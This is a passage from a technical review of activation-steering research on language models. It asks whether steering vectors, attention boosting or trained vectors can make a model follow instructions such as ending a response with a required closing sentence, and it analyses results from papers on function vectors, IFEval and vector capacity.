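| Past to present | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Plural to singular | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Antonyms | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

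The network beat the trained fixed vector on seven of the nine tasks, so adapting the vector to the word generally helps. Part of its lead may come from its 2.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 1,280 for each fixed vector in GPT-2-large. But the fixed vectors also had an advantage, because each was used for only one task, so there was no need to identify the task.

Jhingran attributes the weakness of fixed vectors to the rank limit and describes the inflection tasks as bijections, but each task runs in one direction, so they aren't bijection tasks in Dong and colleagues' sense. Dong and colleagues' task vectors did well on one-way inflection, with 0.95 for "-ing" forms on Llama. A score of 0.10 or less from the same kind of vector on GPT-2 must have another cause, such as the model or the details of the extraction. The trained fixed vectors also did much better than the ten-example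 prompts at turning inflected words back into their basic forms, which would be strange if the vector were only a blend of such examples.

One of the controls comes close to measuring the 1/K bound. Jhingran trained a version of the network without the summary of worked examples, leaving it only the new word. The correct answer for a present-tense verb could be its "-ing" form or its past tense, and the word alone doesn't determine which. With two equally common answers, average accuracy can't exceed about 50%. The network scored 32% on "-ing" forms and 40% on past tenses, an average of 36%. With the summary, it scored 80% and 83%. When Jhingran gave it the summary from the wrong task, it scored 6% and 1%.

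The summary helped only with tasks the network was trained on. On a task that Jhingran left out of training, the network scored between 0 and 0.03 even with the right summary. Like that task, a closing sentence that a user has just written would not have been in the training data.

### Antonyms in small and larger models

Antonyms were the worst case for vectors in GPT-2. The trained fixed vector scored 0.42 and the network 0.30. On the larger model, the network scored only 0.35, compared with 0.80 for prompting. Training the network on antonyms alone, at twice the width and for twice as long, raised its score only to 0.36. Jhingran concludes that a vector can replace the prompt for rules such as "add -ing" but not for arbitrary pairings of words.

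Results on other models make this hard to accept as a general rule. In experiments by Hendel and colleagues, task vectors for antonyms scored between 0.68 and 0.76 on all seven models, compared with 0.70 to 0.82 for full prompts. Dong and colleagues found 0.73 and 0.83. The function vector for GPT-J scored only 48.2%, but a fixed output would score far lower. Fixed vectors also handle capitals well, which are as arbitrary as antonyms, since no rule leads from "Syria" to "Damascus".

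Jhingran also argues that a vector can't store a table of pairs that the model lacks. That is surely right for a large table, but GPT-2-XL gave the right antonym for 80% of words after ten examples, so the antonym pairs must already be in its weights. The vector only has to get the model to use them.

More likely, the vectors in this experiment weren't good enough. Jhingran had only 160 antonym pairs, kept some of them for testing, and trained on antonyms and eight inflection tasks together. Model size may matter too, although the smallest model Hendel and colleagues used was less than twice as large as GPT-2-XL and reached 0.68. That model also gave the right antonym for 37% of words with no examples, so part of its score wasn't due to the vector. Jhingran's extracted vectors failed just as badly on the inflections, where the same method worked on every model Hendel and colleagues tried,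 which suggests that the problem wasn't limited to antonyms.

### What the steered model computes from

The successes of function vectors support the view that the vector specifies a task, which the model then carries out much as it would if given worked examples. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this view in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* and found reasons to doubt it.

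They used function vectors for past tenses in a Qwen model and for English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model, and chose a layer and strength for each at which steering worked well. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with scrambled answers, so the models couldn't learn the task from them. For each of 64 new prompts per model, they measured how much an intervention increased the right answer's lead over a wrong one. As a reference, they took the activations the model produces when the examples are intact and copied them into the last token at the chosen layer and every later layer. An effect of 1 means the intervention increased the lead as much as this copying did.

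| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The model's own activation, copied in at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations with intact and with scrambled examples. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When scaled to the length of the natural change, they had almost no effect, and neither did the model's own activation.

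Llama responded specifically to the right function vector. Other directions of the same length, including the function vector for a different task, had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. Qwen's response was not specific to the right vector. Three other directions taken from its activations had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, all larger than the function vector's effect, and a random direction reached 0.175. So in Qwen, some of what looks like triggering the right procedure may come from adding a very large vector in any of several directions.

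Shih and colleagues also kept the task the same but changed which words counted as its answers. Without steering, the models adopted the new answers. The effect of steering didn't switch to the new answers, and part of it stayed attached to the original words. This fits the finding that a trained vector depends on its task's answer words better than it fits the idea that a function vector contains only the name of a procedure.

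It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with the results of Hendel and colleagues, who also copied in the model's own activation at a single layer and recovered most of the accuracy. The scrambled examples may account for part of the difference, because later layers could attend to them and undo the change, whereas Hendel and colleagues usually had no examples in the prompt. But they also tested conflicting examples, and when the prompt demonstrated past tenses while the task vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

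The choice of layer may matter more. Shih and colleagues intervened at layers 7 and 8, where the function vectors worked. In the Llama model that Dong and colleagues examined, information from the examples' answers reached the last arrow at around layer 12, just before the best layer for inserting a task vector. At layer 7 or 8, the model's own activation may not yet contain the task. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, and they leave open the possibility that the model represents the task elsewhere or builds it later.

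Shih and colleagues did find an activation that a model computes from in the full sense. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation at the token where the model had written it, but left the text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered bit in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for the same kind of change in other directions. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

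An instruction with an argument needs this behaviour, in which the activation holds a value and the model uses it in whatever comes next. But the added vector has to match the value wanted. A vector that always wrote the same bit would have the same bound as any other fixed vector, here with K = 2. The model had also learned, through training on written traces, to keep the state at that particular token. Chat models have had no comparable training to look for a closing sentence in one place.

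### From single words to a required sentence

The results on single words carry over best when the instruction is in the prompt, because the model can then copy the sentence and the 1/K bound no longer applies. In one such task from Hendel and colleagues, models had to repeat the last letter of a list. They succeeded at most 24% of the time unaided, and between 60% and 100% of the time with a task vector that was the same for every list. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors also help GPT-J pick out a person's name from a sentence. A fixed vector can evidently make a model repeat the right part of its prompt. This may be how the End Checker vector helped three of the four chat models when the written instruction was present.

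Without the written instruction, the successes on single words don't carry over to sentences, because the word in the query determines the answer, whereas the base query doesn't determine which sentence is required. No improvement in how researchers obtain the vector changes this. That leaves only fixed vectors for a single known sentence. Neither the bound nor the rank limit is an obstacle there, because K is 1 and a task with one output needs only a rank-one map.

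The evidence for that case is thin, because almost all these experiments score a single token. Todd and colleagues count an answer as correct if its first token is right. Getting every token right in a 12-token closing sentence is much harder. If a steered model got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce the whole sentence only 0.95¹² ≈ 54% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because earlier tokens help the model predict later ones. Once it has written "Is there anything else", the rest is easy to predict, but the first words of "Naomi thanks you for reading." make the rest less predictable than that.

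Vectors have produced longer outputs in a few cases, but many different wordings would have counted as success. Yang and colleagues trained a vector to make answers favour short-term rewards, and a language model rated how short-sighted the answers were. The French function vector sometimes led GPT-J to go on to translate a whole sentence after the one word it had been asked about.

The timing also differs. A task vector acts at the last token before the answer, so the model can use it immediately. But a vector for a closing sentence would have to leave most of the response unchanged and take effect only when the model is about to stop.

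## The view that a constant push does not do what a prompt does

An instruction about a closing sentence stays in the prompt throughout the response, but it matters mainly at the end. A steering vector with constant strength pushes equally hard at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte think such differences help explain why steering often does worse than prompting, and they measured what a prompt does to the activations token by token.

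### What a prompt does to each token

Suppose a model has written a response to a prompt that consists of a base query and an instruction. We can run the model on that response twice, once after the full prompt and once after the query alone. The response is the same in both runs, so any difference Δᵢ between the activations at response token i comes from the instruction. Adding Δᵢ to the activation from the query-only run gives the activation from the full-prompt run. In this sense a prompt is a form of steering, with a different vector at each token. Stolfo and colleagues computed this difference for each example only at the last token of the prompt, then averaged it across examples.

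Heyman and Vandeputte set out two assumptions under which a constant vector would match the prompt's effect at a layer:

- One direction: every Δᵢ is a multiple of the same vector z, so Δᵢ = cᵢz.
- Equal size: Δᵢ has the same length at every token.

The equal-size assumption fails. Prompting Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic changed its layer 16 activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Heyman and Vandeputte report similar behaviour for other traits and models. The effect was strong at the ends of sentences and at what they call branching points, such as where a reply could go on to either agree with the user or object.

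They show this on a few examples of personality prompts and did not measure it for IFEval instructions. For an End Checker instruction, the effect would probably be small through most of the response and large just before the closing sentence, where the model would otherwise stop or write something else. Once it has written "Hope you agree", it may not need the prompt much to finish.

A constant vector is badly suited to adding a closing sentence. In a 300-token response that ends with a 12-token closing sentence, it makes 288 of its 300 pushes before the sentence should begin. A vector strong enough to produce the sentence at the end may also produce it too early or distort the text before it.

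### A strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction z but compute the strength from each token's own activation xᵢ:

λᵢ = max(0, w·xᵢ + b)

xᵢ → xᵢ + αλᵢz

Training determines w, b and z for each instruction, and α scales the whole intervention. The strength is zero at any token where w·xᵢ + b is negative, so the method can leave most tokens unchanged.

An activation could plausibly contain enough information to set the strength, because a token's activation already helps determine how much the token takes from the instruction. Attention computes a query from that activation and compares it with a key for each earlier token. In the formula, w plays the role of the instruction's key.

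Stolfo and colleagues also vary the steering strength from token to token, but they do so to bring every activation to the same level along the steering direction, whereas a prompt's effect is uneven.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method in two ways. In the first, they trained it to imitate the prompt by minimizing the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations. In the second, they trained it to make the prompted response more probable. They tried both at a single layer and at all layers, and trained constant vectors in the same ways for comparison.

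With a strength like this, a vector for the End Checker could stay inactive through the body of a response and switch on when the activation indicates the response is nearly over. That would solve the timing problem, but z would still be the same for every closing sentence.

### The format test again

Heyman and Vandeputte reran the IFEval format test on the four models that Stolfo and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of instructions the models followed, averaged over 12 instruction types. Its trained methods are the ones trained to make the prompted response more probable.

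| Method | Phi-3 | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, no written instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' method | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Constant trained vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant trained vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
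| Token-specific strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction, no steering | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

There is strong evidence for varying the steering strength at one layer. The constant and token-specific methods used the same layers and training objective, but on Phi-3 the constant vector had no effect, while the token-specific one raised accuracy by about 50 points.

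The comparison with Stolfo and colleagues' method is less well controlled. Stolfo and colleagues found no useful layer on Phi-3 for at least four of the 12 types, including the End Checker, and left the model unsteered for those. For the End Checker, Heyman and Vandeputte steered a layer halfway up each model. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they also removed training examples in which the model had failed to follow the instruction.

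Constant vectors applied at all layers also did well, coming within about seven points of the token-specific method on Phi-3 and beating it on Mistral, though Mistral's text became less coherent. Applying the same push at every token is therefore not always a serious handicap.

The personality experiments suggest why. Later layers can apparently turn a constant push into something more like the effect of a prompt. A constant vector added at one layer initially moved the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but by later layers the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones. In the examples from Llama 3.2 3B, the changes had also begun to show the prompt's uneven pattern by then. On that model, constant vectors trained at all layers to imitate the prompt made the model express the traits slightly more strongly than prompting or the token-specific method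 did, at the same level of coherence.

### Instructions with and without arguments

The method doesn't model the arguments of five types: multiple sections, bullet points, highlighted sections, words in capitals, and the End Checker. Heyman and Vandeputte also report the averages without these types.

Since every type counts equally, the two sets of averages also give the score on the five types they left out. If T is the average over all 12 types and S the average over the other seven, the average over the five is

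(12T − 7S) / 5

For Phi-3 with token-specific steering at all layers, this is (12 × 69.0 − 7 × 78.8) / 5 ≈ 55. The table compares that method with prompting on both groups.

| Model | No argument: steering | No argument: prompting | Argument: steering | Argument: prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 55 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6 | 67.8 | 56 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 | 63.4 | 50 | 60 |
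| Gemma 2 9B | 78.1 | 85.4 | 63 | 86 |

Steering did better than prompting on three of the four models when the instruction had no argument, but did worse on all four when the instruction had one. This is expected if a better-timed push can convey a fixed requirement but not one that changes with the input.

The steering scores on the argument types are still well above zero, but four of the five types take a number, which a response can match by luck. The unsteered models passed 12% to 23% of the time. Heyman and Vandeputte give no separate score for the End Checker, which could have been zero. If it was, the other four types would have averaged 69% on Phi-3.

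The 1/K bound from the previous section still applies, because the strength at each token depends only on the query and the response so far.

### Where one direction is not enough

When Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method to imitate the prompt, the error barely fell for several types of instruction. They conclude that a single direction can't reproduce the prompt's effect in those cases, even if its strength varies.

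They don't name the types, but arguments can't be the only cause. On Phi-3, the single-layer version trained for imitation scored 29.3, compared with 62.8 for the version trained on the text of the responses. Leaving out the five argument types raised the second score to 69.7 but left the first at 29.3, so imitation worked badly even when the required property never changed.

Training a vector to imitate the prompt's effect on the activations usually gave worse results on IFEval than training it on the text, though the reverse was true for the personality traits. A vector can therefore produce the right output without closely reproducing that effect, which complicates the idea that steering fails because it doesn't act like a prompt.

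If, as in the earlier decomposition, the prompt's effect just before the closing sentence is m + aₖ, where aₖ belongs to sentence k, then different sentences require different directions. A single direction can't provide these, because changing λᵢ only moves the activation along the same line. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest using several directions, which would allow more varied effects, but the model would still need information about which sentence to write.

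### Whether the push has to come at the end

A steering vector may be able to affect the end of a response without being applied there. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting with it, and let the model generate the rest without steering. They tested this on four Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

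In two of the tasks, the models had to reason through a maths problem and then write the final answer in a particular format, either in plain text or inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The brief push still influenced the answer's format long after it ended. Steering every token sometimes gave stronger control, but the brief push usually reduced accuracy less.

So a late effect doesn't require a late push. But the required format was the same for every problem, so the vector didn't have to carry a changing argument. Zhu and Zhu don't know how the effect lasted. The push may have changed an internal state that persisted, or it may have changed the first words, which then influenced the rest. The second mechanism would be of little use for a closing sentence, because the opening of an essay about Messi normally gives no sign of how it has to end.

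Later tokens can also attend directly to the steered token, much as they attend to a prompt. Zhu and Zhu analysed when this can replace an instruction. An attention head's output for the token it is processing is a weighted average over the available tokens:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies and aⱼ is the weight it receives. Suppose a one-token instruction p follows the last token n of the query. Removing p leaves the output unchanged if n now receives the weight aₙ + aₚ and supplies

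(aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

Zhu and Zhu prove that adding one suitable vector to n can make both changes at once, if n's weight can be changed without changing the information n supplies and all the other activations stay fixed.

Different tokens in the response use the instruction to different degrees. A token that gives p three times as much weight as n should get three quarters of its blend from p, while one that gives p a tenth as much weight as n should get only one eleventh from p. The vector sets the same blend for every token, so it can't be right for both. If the instruction concerns the closing sentence, tokens early in the response would need very little of the instruction and those near the end would need a great deal.

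Measurements on OLMo 3 7B fit this account. The mismatch between steering and prompting grew as the attending token's query moved away from the query used to fit the vector. It also tended to grow with the number of instruction tokens, and an instruction that quotes a closing sentence would usually have a dozen or more. The vector also depends on vₚ, so each new sentence would need its own vector.

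### When the sentence is in the prompt

When the prompt contains the written instruction, the model can copy the sentence, so the vector only needs to make the model more likely to comply. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this by combining prompting with their single-layer token-specific method. A language model rated the coherence of the responses from 0 to 100.

| Model | Prompt: accuracy | Prompt: coherence | With steering: accuracy | With steering: coherence |
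|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 94.6 |

Accuracy rose on every model. Coherence fell negligibly on the larger Gemma but by six points on Mistral. Some of the loss in coherence comes from the instructions themselves. On Phi-3, the written instruction alone lowered coherence from 92.4 to 84.6.

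The direction still didn't contain the argument, but it no longer had to, so steering now helped with the argument types too. By the same calculation as before, their average rose from 79% to 91% on Phi-3, from 65% to 72% on the smaller Gemma, from 60% to 84% on Mistral, and from 86% to 88% on the larger Gemma.

For Phi-3, the 91% average over five types also means that the End Checker must have scored at least 55%, even if the other four were perfect. The figures for prompting alone set no such minimum, so we don't know how much of that score came from steering.

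Even a constant vector can be useful in this setting. On Phi-3, the constant trained vector at one layer had no effect by itself, but combining this kind of vector with the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5 to 78.9. A weak push may be enough to make the model comply when it is already close to doing so.

### Strengthening attention to the instruction

If the instruction is in the prompt, researchers can also leave the residual stream alone and make the model attend more to the instruction. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called InstABoost. They add a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, in every head and layer. This multiplies the token's weight by M = eᴮ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the instruction originally received a share p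 of a head's attention, its new share is

Mp / (Mp + 1 − p)

With M = 5, a share of 10% becomes about 36%, while a share of 0.1% becomes only about 0.5%. A constant boost therefore has the most effect where the model already attends to the instruction, so the model still determines when the instruction takes effect. If the instruction asks for a particular closing sentence, the boost could have a small effect during the body of the response and a large one near the end.

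Guardieiro and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with 15 tasks. On persona tasks, the success rate rose from 86.0% with the instruction alone to 92.5% with the boost. On emotion tasks, it rose from 69.3% to 88.0%, compared with 52.7% for an averaged vector. The boost made no difference to question answering and slightly lowered the score on avoiding toxic text, from 64% to 62%, a drop that could be due to chance.

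The paper gives identical scores for the averaged vector and another steering method in all five groups of tasks. One of the two rows may be a copying error, so the figure for the averaged vector may be wrong.

Too large a boost can leave too little attention for the rest of the prompt. At M = 19, an instruction that began with 10% of the attention would have 68%. Guardieiro and colleagues found only a small, gradual decline in fluency and relevance as they raised M. SpotLight, an earlier method that forces the instruction to receive at least a set share of attention, did worse. With SpotLight at a high setting, a model told to be sad was asked "How do you define art?" and described its sadness, ignoring the question. Guardieiro and colleagues didn't test InstABoost on IFEval or on instructions to include exact sentences.

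Kang and Kim did use IFEval. Their method, DIRECTER, multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by 100. For each next token, it accepts the steered model's top choice only if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own top choice. If the unsteered model's top choice has a probability of 0.6, the steered choice needs at least 0.3. When a choice fails this test, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and it uses the unsteered prediction if nothing passes.

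On Llama 3.1 8B, DIRECTER raised the share of individual instructions followed from 81.5% to 84.8%. IFEval accuracy also rose by about two to three points on three Qwen 2.5 models, but hardly at all on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model marked 91.7% of the steered responses as completing the underlying task, compared with 84.8% without steering, and writing quality did not change.

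The adjustment at each token matters. When Kang and Kim fixed the number of steered layers for the whole response, steering a few layers helped slightly and steering many lowered accuracy steeply. However, part of the gain may have little to do with the instruction, because scaling the keys of random prompt tokens raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for the full method.

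The check also shows how much such a method relies on the written instruction. If the prompt requires the ending "Naomi thanks you for reading.", the unsteered model may already give "Naomi" a reasonable probability when the response is almost complete, and steering can make it the most likely next word. Without the written instruction, "Naomi" would be very improbable and the check would reject it.

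### Whether compliance has a direction of its own

If steering only has to strengthen compliance, one direction might work for every instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for such a direction in four chat models. They paired 100 tasks with each of five instruction types. One type, the End Checker, required a closing phrase that changed from task to task. A résumé, for example, had to end with "Looking forward to contributing to innovative projects."

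They trained a linear probe, which projects an activation onto one direction, to predict from the end of the prompt whether the response would comply. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar instruction types, but averaged only 0.50 to 0.56 on a type left out of training. For the End Checker, it scored 0.42 to 0.59, depending on the model and layer.

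Training on more types didn't help. With 23 types in eight categories, the average for an unseen category stayed between 0.41 and 0.57. Heo and colleagues conclude that there may be no global direction for following instructions.

Even the good scores on new tasks may not mean that the probe detected compliance. Success rates varied widely by instruction type. Phi-3 complied with 14% of the End Checker instructions but with every instruction to use a word a certain number of times. If Heo and colleagues trained one probe on all five types together, as their description suggests, it could have done well just by recognizing the instruction type. Ranking each prompt by the success rate of its type would score about 0.91 on Phi-3 and between 0.79 and 0.85 on the other models, slightly above the probe's score on every model. A probe that had learned only to recognize types would also fail on a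 new type, as this probe did.

Heo and colleagues then steered with a direction trained on all five types. The success rate rose by two to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% on Mistral, while random directions lowered it on every model. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the examples used to find the direction included the test prompts. The paper doesn't report the gain for the End Checker separately.

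On the End Checker, the four models produced the required phrase only 14% to 27% of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement. The phrase was in the prompt, so having it available to copy is evidently not enough.

A direction specific to the End Checker may work better than a general one. Stolfo and colleagues' averaged End Checker vector helped three of four models in validation when the prompt included the instruction. Averaging loses the individual sentences, but this does no harm there because the model can read the one it needs in the prompt.

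## How much content one vector can hold

When the prompt leaves out the required closing sentence, the steering vector has to supply it. A steering vector for a current model contains thousands of numbers, but most steering methods fix its direction in advance and vary only its strength. Changing the strength is enough to switch a property on or set a quantity, but different words need different directions.

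### An amount

Length is the clearest case of a quantity. Stolfo and colleagues thought it impractical to compute a vector for every possible length, so they relied on their one conciseness direction, which they computed from 50 base queries. The full results for the movie plot show how Phi-3's answer shrank as they raised the strength:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
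| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

Answers to 50 test queries also got shorter as the strength rose, and a vector for verbosity made them longer. But strength controls length imprecisely. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed 25 words and added a sentence, while raising it from 10 to 20 removed 122 words. Anyone who wanted exactly 100 words would have to find the right strength by trial and error, and that strength would probably differ for another request.

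The researchers also added limits of one to five sentences to 200 queries and steered with a strength of 20. Compliance rose for all five limits. One vector can work for all of them because a shorter answer never breaks a maximum. When the instruction asked for an exact number of sentences, they computed a separate vector for each number and kept the instruction in the prompt. The gain was significant for four of the five numbers. On a t-SNE plot, the vectors for the different lengths formed a rough line from short to long, as one would expect if the model represents length partly as a quantity.

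When an instruction's argument is a number, the steering strength can sometimes encode it. The 1/K bound doesn't apply if someone sets the strength for each request, because that person supplies the missing number. Closing sentences don't form a scale like this, so there is no reason for a strength of 12 to produce "Hope you agree with me." and a strength of 13 to produce "Naomi thanks you for reading."

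### A word

Each word needs its own direction. Stolfo and colleagues successfully used keyword vectors computed from random queries, most of which had nothing to do with the word. In their tests on 86 IFEval prompts, steering did little harm to the answers. Phi-3's quality grade fell by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The avoidance vectors tended to promote the forbidden word because an instruction not to mention fish, for example, still contains the word "fish". Suppose the instruction to include a word contributes w + i to the activation and the instruction to avoid it contributes w + e, where w represents the word itself, and i and e represent including and avoiding it. Adding the avoidance vector also adds w, which can outweigh the effect of e. Subtracting the inclusion vector contributes −w − i, which pushes the activation away from the word.

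The token scores fit this account. The vector for avoiding "fish" gave high scores to "fish" and "marine", and the one for avoiding "books" gave a high score to "book". The vector for avoiding "adult" was one of the exceptions, and gave high scores to "youth" and "children". In validation, subtracting inclusion vectors consistently worked better than adding avoidance vectors. One model told not to use the word "step" still wrote "By following these steps", but it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide" when the inclusion vector was subtracted.

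Only one of the nine published examples is a phrase. The top tokens listed for the vector for avoiding "water vapor" include "water" and the Spanish "agua", but not "vapor". The vector may still contain "vapor", since the scores measure only its effect on the next token, and "vapor" might follow once the model has written "water".

### From one word to another

Vectors can also replace one word with another. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) built such vectors for 15 target nouns by having a model guess words from clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it paired a prompt with clues for "bank" (money, finance, teller, account) with a prompt with clues for "treasury" (money, finance, bonds, reserve). It averaged the differences between the two prompts over about 130 such pairs and added the result to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 11.

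Given "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model continued with "treasury" and the steered one with "bank". GPT-4o graded the continuations from 0 for no shift towards the target to 2 for a clear one. The average was 0.66, less than a partial shift, in sentences that called for the original word. It rose to 1.28 in sentences that called for the target word, but the unsteered model usually writes the target there anyway.

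On unrelated sentences, the average was only 0.18. The vector is therefore precise, but at this strength it mostly affects which word the model chooses among those that already fit. When a user chooses the closing sentence, the text before it doesn't make that sentence likely in the same way.

A vector built from "treasury" alone didn't reliably work where the model would have written "lender" or "branch". The researchers therefore averaged vectors that led from five words to the same target. For the three targets they examined, the five vectors had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Even so, the averaged vector scored 0.79 on sentences that required one of the five words and 0.59 on sentences that required related words that weren't used to build it.

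This can work because averaging keeps the part the vectors share and shrinks the parts that differ. If the five vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.35 with one another, the shared part makes up 35% of each one's squared length. If the remaining parts are at right angles to one another, averaging cuts their contribution from 65% to 13% of that original squared length, so the shared part makes up 35/48, or 73%, of the average's squared length. Here the shared part includes the word the model should write, but for the End Checker, the words it should write are in the parts that shrink.

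### A whole sentence

The best evidence that one vector can specify a sentence is the work that gave steering vectors their name. Subramani and colleagues started with a random vector z for each target sentence and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximize

Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

where xₜ is the sentence's t-th token. To test a vector, they gave the model only a marker for the start of a text, added the vector, and had the model write the most probable token at each step.

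The experiments used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. The sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Each source supplied eight sentences in each of eight length ranges, from 5–10 words up to 40–128. The experiments measured success with BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words in the output with those in the target. A score of 100 means the two match.

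| Where they added the vector | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Just before the token scores | 6.72 | – |

Steering at every token gave a BLEU score of at least 95 at every layer except the first and last. After the last layer, almost no computation remains before the token scores that could turn one vector into a sequence of different words.

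Adding the vector at the first token alone was enough to determine the whole sentence. The model's knowledge of language helps, because each correct word makes the next easier to predict. Recovery was worse when Subramani and colleagues shuffled the words of the book sentences, and worse still when they used random tokens.

Limiting the vector to fewer free numbers lowered BLEU from 100 with 768 numbers to 93.9 with 576, 83.3 with 384 and 43.4 with 192. The losses were in the longer sentences, and even the smallest vectors could recover short ones. A closing sentence of a dozen words therefore shouldn't need even this small model's full capacity.

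### Averaging trained sentence vectors

In the same experiments, Subramani and colleagues trained eight vectors from different starting points for each of 64 book sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the target perfectly. The mean of each sentence's eight vectors also worked, with a BLEU score of 99.4.

The researchers also moved in steps between the vectors for pairs of sentences. Halfway between the vectors for "all was hot and good." and "when it finally came, my turkey sandwich was kinda blah.", the model wrote "all was good". Halfway between the vectors for a sentence about a restaurant called Four Peaks and one about not knowing any better when young, it wrote "when you're young."

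At the halfway point, which is the mean of the two vectors, the model produced neither sentence for either pair. The researchers tested only two pairs, and they trained these vectors instead of computing them from prompts. Still, the result supports the view that averaging vectors for different closing sentences can produce a vector that fails, even if each would have worked alone.

### More than a thousand tokens

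Later work packed far longer texts into one vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a vector in front of the text as if it were an extra token, instead of adding it to existing activations. They trained a new vector for each text for up to 5,000 steps and looked for the longest texts on which the model predicted more than 99% of tokens correctly.

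The table gives these lengths for passages from books and for random words. It also gives the average number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about a text.

| Model | Books: tokens | Books: bits | Random words: tokens | Random words: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
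| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

For the Llama models, the vector holds nearly the same number of bits for both kinds of text, although the text lengths differ by a factor of up to about two. The text's unpredictability, rather than its length, therefore limits how much fits. Memorization of books doesn't explain the results, because the Llama models did equally well on fan fiction that appeared after their release.

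A token picked at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens carries log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits. If all 12 tokens of a closing sentence were that unpredictable, the sentence would need about 204 bits, or 4% of what one vector supplied to the 8-billion-parameter model. A real sentence needs fewer bits because its tokens are more predictable.

The figure of 1,568 tokens is somewhat too high. The accuracy test gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, even after a mistake. When the model writes freely, one early error can make everything after it wrong. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on the same model in *Progressive Cramming*. They got 99.96% accuracy with the correct tokens supplied but only 40% in free writing, and in another set of runs the figures were 99.7% and 1.3%. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens.

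They fixed this by lengthening the target one token at a time and stopping once the model no longer reproduced it perfectly. Their vectors then held 1,438 tokens on average, with no errors when the model wrote freely. The claim about capacity therefore holds under a stricter test, with an average only slightly lower than before.

### The same capacity, obtained differently

How much of this capacity a vector uses depends on how researchers obtain it. *GradMem* (2026) stored 32 tokens in one vector for Llama 3.2 3B at 99% accuracy, using two training steps and a trained adapter. Kuratov and colleagues stored 1,024 tokens in one vector for the same model, using up to 5,000 steps. The two-step method falls far short of the limit, but its vectors could still hold most closing sentences.

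An averaged vector's direction depends on the prompts used to compute it, and it can be quite different from the direction that training would find. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of vector on Gemma 3 12B. In one of their tasks, the model had to learn which mathematical function a random codename stood for. They trained a vector that they added wherever the codename appeared. They also computed a vector by averaging the model's activations over many uses of the function's real name and subtracting its activation for the codename.

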